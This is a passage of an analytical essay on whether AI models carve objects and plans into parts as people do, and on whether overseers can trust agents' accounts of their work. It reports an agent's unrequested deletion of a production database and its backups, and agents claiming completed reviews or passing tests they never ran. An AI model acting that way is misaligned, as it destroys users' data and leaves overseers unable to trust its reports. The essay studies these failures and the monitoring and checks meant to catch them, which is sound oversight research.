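Bob's variable accounts for everything the two pieces have in common, including the colour, so it must determine the colour. Conversely, Bob could use a complete description of either the guard or the housing as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be a function of both descriptions only if each piece alone reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

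This guarantee works in only one direction. For example, if Bob uses the complete description of the guard, Alice can't tell from the colour whether the guard has a scratch. But if both learners use natural latents, each can work out the other's from their own.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two runs of 1,000 flips each. Unless the coin is close to fair, both runs have the same majority. On average, one run leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a single flip of a fair coin. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

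In many cases, no natural latent exists. If the guard's colour matched the housing's on only 80% of saws, the two colours would still be correlated, but neither would determine the other. No variable could then satisfy both conditions exactly.

### Who chooses the pieces?

For questions about parts, the theorem's most important assumption is that Alice and Bob already agree on how to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂. In the example, they had separated the guard from the housing before the theorem applied, and the concept it guaranteed was a colour. The theorem therefore can't explain why both of them would treat the guard as a part.

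The split also affects which latents are natural. Wentworth and Lorell also consider 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias. A single roll reveals very little about the bias, but 500 rolls reveal it fairly precisely. The bias is therefore a good approximate natural latent for two batches of 500 rolls but a poor one for 1,000 separate rolls. Similarly, a gas's temperature can be determined from a chunk of the gas but not from a single molecule.

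Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis object to this dependence on the choice of variables. Wentworth replies that the universe's local structure strongly favours one way of dividing it, since a variable that mixed the states of several distant places would make little sense. That is a good reason to choose connected regions of space, but it doesn't determine whether those regions should be saws, blades or the teeth of blades.

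A reader's comment on the post *Natural latents: the concepts* raises a related worry about circularity. To the commenter, starting from the idea that dogs are things and working backwards seems less objective than thermodynamics, which began by observing what heat does and arrived at its concepts later.

One could try to find the pieces with natural latents. In a video of someone carrying a running saw, almost any patch of the saw shows how the saw is moving, but only patches of the blade show that the blade is spinning. The patches that share the spin are a subset of those that share the saw's movement, so the blade would be nested inside the saw. This is only a sketch, and it would miss the factory inspector's guard, because the guard is bolted to the housing and moves with it.

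The hypothesis is also hard to test as long as it is about "most" learners, because anyone can dismiss a system that lacks an expected concept as an exception. A fair test has to specify the learners in advance, and neural networks are the best-studied learners.

### Do models become more alike as they grow?

Huh et al. (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation of reality. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

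Their main measure is how much two models agree about which items are most similar to a given item. Suppose a vision model is given a photograph of a saw and a language model is given its caption. Each model finds the ten most similar items in the same collection of captioned photographs, the vision model by comparing pictures and the language model by comparing captions. If two items appear in both lists, the score for the saw is 0.2. The overall score is the average over all the items.

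Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, though the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference. They also note that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

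Later studies have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even when two models have nothing in common. Longer embeddings inflate certain measures, and when researchers report only the best pair of layers, a model with more layers is more likely to score high by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times, found a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded, and counted only the excess above it, rescaled so that a perfect score remains 1. If the real score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.20, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

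Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, which compares the whole collection at once, but stayed near 0.85 with the neighbour score. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between items or on the overall arrangement.

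*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the items into the network with the shortest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. On the same 204 pairs, this measure also tended to rise with the models' size.

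They then gave less credit to shared neighbours and links when the two models disagreed about the distance. The parameter τ sets how strict this adjustment is. The second column of the table shows the effect of τ when two distances differ by 10%, and the other columns show how much of each average score remained.

| τ | Credit when distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Spanning tree score remaining |
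|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable because a stricter rule always gives less credit. Better evidence is that the rise with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter. This suggests that as models grow, they agree more on which items are related, but their agreement on how closely those items are related grows much less. A spanning tree also differs from a parse tree because it links a saw to whatever most resembles it, and no item in it is a whole that contains the others.

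The score also depends on the size of the collection. The original test used 1,024 captioned images, so the ten nearest items were the nearest 1%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. In the larger collections, pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, stayed far more similar than pairs that mixed the two.

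Koepke and colleagues give an example of why vision and language models agree less about which items are most alike as a collection grows. In a small collection, the nearest item to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement score hardly changed with the size of the collection. They conclude that the models share coarse categories but arrange the details differently.

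Another of their results fits this conclusion less well. They compared how models rank the similarities between images within one ImageNet category, using long captions for the language models. Agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. For the average positions of whole categories, the ratio was 84% (0.79 between vision and language models, 0.94 between vision models). By this measure, vision and language models agreed about as well on similarities within categories as on similarities between them.

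They also tested 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer and stronger models didn't match vision models as closely as the original trend predicted, though the trend partly continued on some tests of language prediction.

Even if models converged completely, they might not divide things as people do. Two networks could agree perfectly about which pictures are similar without representing an object's parts, such as the blade of a saw.

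### When a concept has no counterpart

A system may also start with human concepts and later replace them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose programmers have defined its goal in terms of its model of the world, or ontology. Suppose the goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

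De Blanc's proposed remedy is a translation between the old model and the new one that makes their predictions match as closely as possible. He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five cells. Its sensors tell it when it is at either end, so the two ends translate cleanly, and so does the goal. But the middle cell of the new corridor corresponds about half to the old second cell and half to the old third.

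If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same translation would give the new middle cell a value of about 0.5. The agent couldn't find out whether standing there meets the goal, because its programmers never decided. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt, and it isn't practical for large models.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a similar problem with a learned model. Their example is a security system that protects a diamond. One network predicts what a camera will show, and people train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using what the first network has computed. People think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The network might instead store what is at every point in space.

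An honest reporter, called a direct translator, would find the points the diamond occupies and convert them into human terms. A human simulator would instead work out what a person would believe after watching the video. If people train the reporter only on cases they can judge correctly, both kinds give the same answers, so training might produce either one. Their answers differ when a robber has tampered with the camera and the video still shows the diamond.

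Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the right correspondence between a network's model of the world and a person's. Preferring simple reporters might not solve it, because the translation can become more complicated as the network's model grows, while simulating a person stays equally hard. Beyond some size, a reporter that simulates a person would be simpler than one that translates.

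A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues more generally that a system trained only on easy cases can't be expected to get every question right. Two situations could agree on every case that people have labelled and still require different answers in a hard one. To be safe, a system that learns only from those labels would always have to answer no in the hard case.

These arguments show only that a mismatch is possible. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and they doubt that an AI system will think purely in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which some of a network's internal processing doesn't resemble a human concept at any level of detail. They also suggest that the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it.

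Natural latents would solve only part of this problem. If "the guard is on" were a natural latent, the theorem would guarantee that some function could recover it from the internal variables of any model that met the theorem's conditions. Ontology identification would still have to find that function.

### How closely do models match people?

A common way to compare models with people is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The THINGS database contains 4.7 million such judgements by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) explains how to score a model against these judgements. The researcher takes the model's embeddings of the three pictures, finds the most similar pair and counts the remaining picture as the model's answer.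 If the similarity is 0.8 for a saw and a hammer, 0.3 for the saw and a banana, and 0.2 for the hammer and the banana, the model's answer is the banana. Random guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time.

People can judge similarity at different levels of abstraction, from telling two breeds of dog apart to grouping dogs with fish instead of furniture. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) found that vision models match people's judgements better at some of these levels than at others. They trained a model to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust other vision models, which reduced the mismatch but didn't remove it. Training can therefore change how closely a model follows human concepts. But these levels form a hierarchy of kinds, in which a dog is an animal, and training a model on them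 doesn't necessarily teach it that a dog has paws.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on categories. The models' embeddings broadly matched the human boundaries between categories but were worse at capturing finer differences in meaning. Most people, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A learner that stored only "bird" for both would save space but lose that difference.

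Shani and colleagues measured this trade-off and found that the models compressed their categories more than people do. The models were more efficient by the mathematical standard the researchers used, whereas people kept details that depend on context. Encoder models, which are built to represent text, matched human categories better than much larger models built to generate text.

Earlier work suggests that the match also depends on the type of knowledge. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' ratings were close to people's on dimensions such as emotion, but less so on what things feel like and how the body moves. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the paper links this to GPT-4's training on images. If the gap persists in newer models, it could affect how they represent parts such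 as handles and triggers, which people know largely through using them. The study tested whole words, though, so it provides no direct evidence about parts.

### What would a test of shared parts measure?

Most of the evidence for and against convergence concerns kinds and similarity. Grouping things by the whole they belong to can give the opposite answer. For example, the odd-one-out task could be changed to use three pieces of two cars of the same model in one photograph.

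| Pieces | Least similar piece | Piece from a different whole |
|---|---|---|
| Car A's wheel, car B's wheel, car A's door | Car A's door | Car B's wheel |
| Saw A's guard, saw B's guard, saw A's handle | Saw A's handle | Saw B's guard |

A model could match people on every judgement in the second column and still fail on the third. A test of whether a model divides things into parts as people do would therefore need many cases where the two columns differ.

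It would also need questions about points within a single object. Researchers could mark three points on a saw, such as a tooth of the blade, the centre of the blade and the handle, and ask which two belong to a part that excludes the third. Most people would probably choose the first two, because both are on the blade. The test should also allow the answer "none", for three points that have only the saw in common. If the model's answers are consistent, enough of them determine a complete tree of nested groups, which researchers could compare with trees from people's answers.

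Such a test wouldn't require people to agree perfectly. With four possible answers (three pairs and "none"), random guessing would match a person's answer 25% of the time. If two people typically agreed on 85% of questions and the model's answers matched people's on 70%, the model's agreement above chance would be (70 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 75%, of that between people. Researchers should report this percentage separately for coarse and fine parts, because training often doesn't determine the level of detail and an average could hide that a model distinguishes only whole objects.

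Unfamiliar objects would make the test harder to pass from memory. A model may have read that saws have guards, but it can't have read a parts list for a machine the researchers just invented. People and models should also mark some of the parts themselves, because supplying the parts in the question partly determines how they divide the object.

The same questions would apply to the steps of a plan. Even if a person and a model agreed on which steps belong together at every level, the poisoning in Anscombe's example would be missing from both trees, because it isn't one of the steps.

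## Can overseers rely on a model's account of a plan or a harm?

Until someone tests whether models divide plans as people do, overseers have to decide how far to trust what a model writes about its own plans and work. Relying on such an account is reasonable if four premises are true:

1. The model represents the parts and wholes that matter in this case.
2. It divides them at the level of detail that people use.
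3. Its report comes from that representation.
4. All of this also holds in unfamiliar cases, and when training rewarded something other than accuracy.

If each of the four premises held independently in 90% of cases, all four would hold together in about 66%. A report could still be right by luck in some of the other cases, but an overseer couldn't tell which ones.

### The right parts, at the right level

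Current models contain a lot of knowledge about which parts things usually have, but they are much less reliable about the parts of a particular object. The models that Luo and colleagues tested detected a missing part only about half the time. There is hardly any evidence about how reliable models are on plans. Looking inside a model can't yet show overseers whether its account is reliable, because the features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary, and ontology identification remains an open problem.

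A single agent may describe a plan at more than one level of detail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 recorded sessions of software developers working with coding agents. In 535 of them, the agent stated its plan both in a task list and in ordinary prose. Agreement between the two versions (F1) averaged only 0.275 out of 1.

Agents typically wrote the task list early, following the wording of the user's request. They wrote the prose plan after reading some code, and it covered the next few steps. The two plans can therefore differ without either being wrong, but an overseer who reads only one may learn little about what is in the other.

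### A plan that loses every backup

Suppose the factory keeps its inspection records in a database on a cloud volume (rented storage that works like a disk). The volume has filled up with old files, and an agent proposes to clean it. The table describes the agent's plan at two levels of detail.

| Coarse plan | What each step affects |
|---|---|
| 1. Copy the database to temporary storage | Copies the live records, but not their backups |
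| 2. Wipe the volume | Deletes the old files, the live records, and the daily, weekly and monthly backups |
| 3. Copy the database back | Restores the live records |
| 4. Check that the inspection app works | Reads the live records |

The coarse plan is accurate, and it looks safe because step 3 seems to restore everything of value that step 2 deletes. The app works at the end, so the final check passes. But the factory no longer has any backups, and it might not find out until it needs one. Some real storage works this way. The *Backups* page in the documentation of Railway, a cloud hosting company, lists the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups".

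More detail helps only if it is the right kind. Wiping a volume can take a single command, so a complete log of commands might have just one entry for step 2. A list of every deleted file would include the backups but could be thousands of lines long. The overseer needs a list of which data each step affects. That list would reveal the loss of the backups because deleting them is part of wiping the volume, but no list of the model's actions, however detailed, would have revealed the false tip to the police.

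In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a storage volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which developers use for testing.

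Railway hosted the volume and has since recovered the data. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab argues that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things, while an agent often doesn't. That may be right, but overseers can't confirm it from the agent's explanation. The agent wrote that explanation only after the founder asked for one, so it needs checking too. A person who hadn't read the list of caveats could have made the same guess.

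### From representation to report

Even a model that represents the right parts may not report them. Probes have found information inside vision-language models that the models didn't use in their answers, although some of those probes may have detected traces of image editing. For agents, researchers can compare a report with the action log that the software around the agent records automatically. The comparison shows whether an overseer can treat the report as a record of the work, but not what the agent represented.

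In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. These figures sound worse than they are, because any short summary leaves out most of the actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Since the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, a report that short could cover at most 7% of the log.

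More worrying is that some reports resemble the plan more than the work. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It actually reads twice, makes two changes and never runs the tests, but reports that it changed the file and ran the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this with a repair index,

Rep = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|,

where R, P and L are the report, plan and log as sequences of action types, |R| is the length of the report, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order. In the example, the plan contains both reported actions and the log contains one, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

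The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports in general weren't closer to the plan than to the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Some of this rise is built into the measure. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be above zero. That doesn't explain why reports mostly resembled the plan more than the log when agents had departed furthest from their plans. The researchers also sorted plans and reports by keywords but logs by the tool used, which may have made plans and reports look more alike.

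One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it normally connects to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, which the test had not shown. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

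### When work is unfinished

Accuracy drops sharply on unfamiliar cases, such as the photographs with missing parts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation in which a model might gain from an inaccurate report. The researchers asked agents to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a payments service. An agent's claim to have done so is true only if it opened every file, which the researchers could check from the log.

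Twelve models attempted up to five such tasks, each with one to four planted defects. The criterion for coverage was lenient, since an agent got credit for a file if it saw even one line found only in that file. A language model then classified each report's claims about coverage.

| Outcome | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
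| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading because they either claimed to be complete or didn't disclose the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that admitted leaving files unopened missed the most defects, but their readers at least knew the review was incomplete.

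Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could cause this, though they tested neither. Graders may reward a convincing report more than an honest admission. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the models always finish them, in which case training never separates finishing the work from saying it is finished. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that OpenAI responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

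The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding and refined them by testing Claude Opus, so the rates don't apply to all work by agents. The leading models of late 2026 are also newer than the ones tested. But long, tedious reviews are the kind of work an overseer is most likely to delegate.

### Parts and wholes of harm

Damage to a part doesn't always harm the whole. A saw that cuts off a worker's finger harms the worker, but a haircut removes part of a person harmlessly, and a surgeon may amputate a gangrenous finger to save the patient's life. Whether losing a part harms a person depends on what the part does for them and what would have happened otherwise.

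To work out who has been harmed, an overseer needs a correct list of the damaged parts and also needs to know who depended on them. A worker is a member of a crew, which Winston and colleagues distinguish from being a component of an object. An injury to one member may leave the crew able to do all its work. The crew can also come to an end without harm to any member, for example if a manager disbands it and gives everyone a better job. Damage to a part can even harm something the part doesn't belong to. A violinist's finger isn't part of the orchestra, but breaking it may ruin the orchestra's concert.

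The number of harms depends on the unit being counted. If a saw cuts off two of a worker's fingers, there are two wounds, one injured person and one accident. Adding together the harm to the fingers and the harm to the worker would count the same loss twice.

The PocketOS deletion raises a different problem, which is that one incident can include separate harms. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is a single entry that describes harm to both the company and its customers. An incident database likewise groups Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) with other reports of the deletion under one incident. Counting the company and its customers separately wouldn't be double counting, because the customers aren't parts of the company and had losses of their own.

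The unit used to measure harm can change which of two agents looks worse. Suppose one agent causes four incidents that each harm one customer, and another causes a single incident that harms fifty. The first is four times as bad by number of incidents, but the second is more than twelve times as bad by number of customers. An overseer who asks a model how much harm a plan could do should therefore specify what to count.

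Steps that are each acceptable can also add up to a harm, so an account that judges every step separately may miss it.

### Setting the questions instead

One reply is that a model doesn't need to divide things into parts the way its overseers do. An inspector can rely on a pressure gauge that has no concept of a boiler, because the inspector decides what to measure and has tested the gauge. Similarly, an overseer can test the model on plans where the answer is known, then ask which backups will exist after step 4 of the real plan. How the model represents the volume doesn't matter, provided that the test plans were similar enough to the real one.

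This reply works well only when the overseer knows which part to ask about. Someone who reads "wipe the volume" followed by "copy the database back" has no obvious reason to ask about backups.

People often don't ask the right question. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes subtly defective. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the subtle defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect.

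*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve participants. In the first, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held only two. The researchers concluded that a list of steps detailed enough to reveal errors is too long to read, but that a summary of the process can hide those errors.

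They then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. When people missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the agent than with the old interface. The study was small, but it suggests that giving people a list of things to check can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

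A broader question, such as what the factory could no longer recover after the plan, covers backups without naming them. But the answer still depends on which losses the model treats as relevant, so the overseer is again relying on how the model divides the situation. Delaying the damage is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the question or the answer. After the PocketOS incident, Railway made all deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours and also delayed the deletion of backups, so anyone who notices a loss in time can undo it, even if they didn't foresee it.

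### Summaries of summaries

When there is too much material for anyone to read, overseers can have a model summarise each piece and then summarise the summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) did this with novels, using a version of GPT-3 that could take in only a small part of a book at a time. A program cut the book into sections and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Each step shortened the text by a factor of about five to ten. At a factor of ten, a novel of 100,000 words becomes 10,000 words, then 1,000, then 100.

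People could supervise the summaries without reading the book, because they judged each one only against the text the model had made it from. But this can also let errors get past them. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that it was for marriage. If a summary made from that one repeats the mistake, it is faithful to its input, so a rater who sees only that input has no reason to object.

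The method can also omit important content without stating anything false. Wu and colleagues give the example of growing resentment between characters, which an author may convey through small details spread over many chapters. If each detail is too minor for its chapter summary, the book summary will leave out a major theme. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its summaries were significantly worse on average than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because errors from every level add up.

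Anthropic has used a similar method to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes two levels of summary.

| Level | What it covers | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction summary | One request and response, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens | The user's intent, real-world outcomes and details such as language, in a few hundred tokens | Most of the wording, images and small steps |
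| Usage summary | Up to hundreds of interaction summaries, usually from one user | Types of use, possible harms and references to representative interactions | Most individual interactions |

The second level can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows. The system also flagged a type of harmful request that its instructions didn't mention, so it doesn't depend entirely on someone having listed the right harms.

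Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. At those rates, a usage summary covering 300 interactions would draw on about 12 summaries that weren't accurate enough and 6 that weren't complete enough. This matters if the errors affect the interactions that show harm.

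Usage summaries were harder to check. Reviewers read each summary first and examined the underlying interactions if they agreed that it suggested a violation. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries highly reliable, but this procedure is much better at catching false alarms than at catching summaries that make harmful use look harmless.

Later work has tried to limit the losses. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, found that going back to the source text during merging consistently gave better results than merging summaries alone, at least for Llama 3.1 models on legal documents and stories. Some of their methods replace intermediate summaries with relevant source passages, and others use the passages to correct the summaries. Anthropic's usage summaries include references to the original interactions, so a person can also go back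 to the source.

The shape of the tree also affects how much detail survives. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) points out that every merge risks losing or inventing information, and recommends merging many pairs at once instead of one pair after another. If a single running summary absorbs 64 pieces in turn, the first piece goes through 63 merges. If the system merges the pieces in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, every piece goes through six. With a 2% chance of losing a detail at each merge, a detail from the first piece survives 28% of the time in the running summary and 89% of the time with pairwise merging.

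An agent that delegates work to other agents also bases its own report partly on theirs. Smyth and colleagues tested six models both working alone and when required to delegate. Delegation increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But when reviews were still incomplete, the models failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the model.

### Which checks have evidence?

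The best-supported check uses a list of parts that people fix beforehand and a program compares with a record the model didn't write. Smyth and colleagues used such a list of files and found that agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. But agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects, so covering the whole list doesn't guarantee good work. The list also can't include a part that nobody considered. If its author doesn't know that wiping a volume deletes the backups, the list may not include them.

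Paired tests, in which one version of each input has a part removed, are also a well-supported way to measure a model's reliability. *MissingBench-Verified* does this with photographs. Smyth and colleagues did something similar with text when they confirmed that a model reported each planted defect and stopped reporting it once they removed it.

For plans, an overseer could write one version that copies the backups elsewhere before the wipe and another that omits this step, then ask the model what will remain after each. A third version should omit an irrelevant step instead, to check that the model isn't just reacting to a shorter plan. These tests would show how often the model notices this kind of loss, but not whether it is right about the plan the factory is about to carry out.

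Separate detectors have a mixed record. The best one that Luo and colleagues tried usually failed to detect that a part was missing, while another often missed parts that were present, finding them in only 17% of the unedited photographs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether an agent's log supported its claims. Of the 99 claims that a human coder also checked, the model accepted 66 and the coder accepted 36, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A simple program that counts the items in a cart or looks for a backup file is probably more reliable, but it can check only what it was written to check.

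An overseer could ask a model to describe its plan at two levels of detail and compare the reports, but this check is largely untested. Agents' task lists and prose plans already agree so little that flagging every difference would cause constant alarms. The overseer would have to look for something narrower, such as a data deletion that appears in a detailed step but that the coarse plan leaves out. The model should write the two reports in separate conversations, as in a test for nested events. Even then, if the model doesn't know that wiping a storage volume will also delete the backups, both reports will omit that harm.

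Probes are promising but unproven for this purpose, given the doubts about image editing. *MCAIR* (2026) applies the idea to agents, using their internal activity to look for false reports that a task is complete.

Rewording a prompt sometimes recovers part of what a model fails to report. When Luo and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to act as a careful visual inspector and work step by step, it detected 46% of the missing parts instead of 29%, though it also reported 7.5% of intact parts as missing, up from 3%. Rewording a prompt takes almost no effort, whereas training a probe requires labelled examples. To train a probe that detects when a plan would lose backups, someone would first have to collect examples of such plans, and so would already have to know that backups were at risk.
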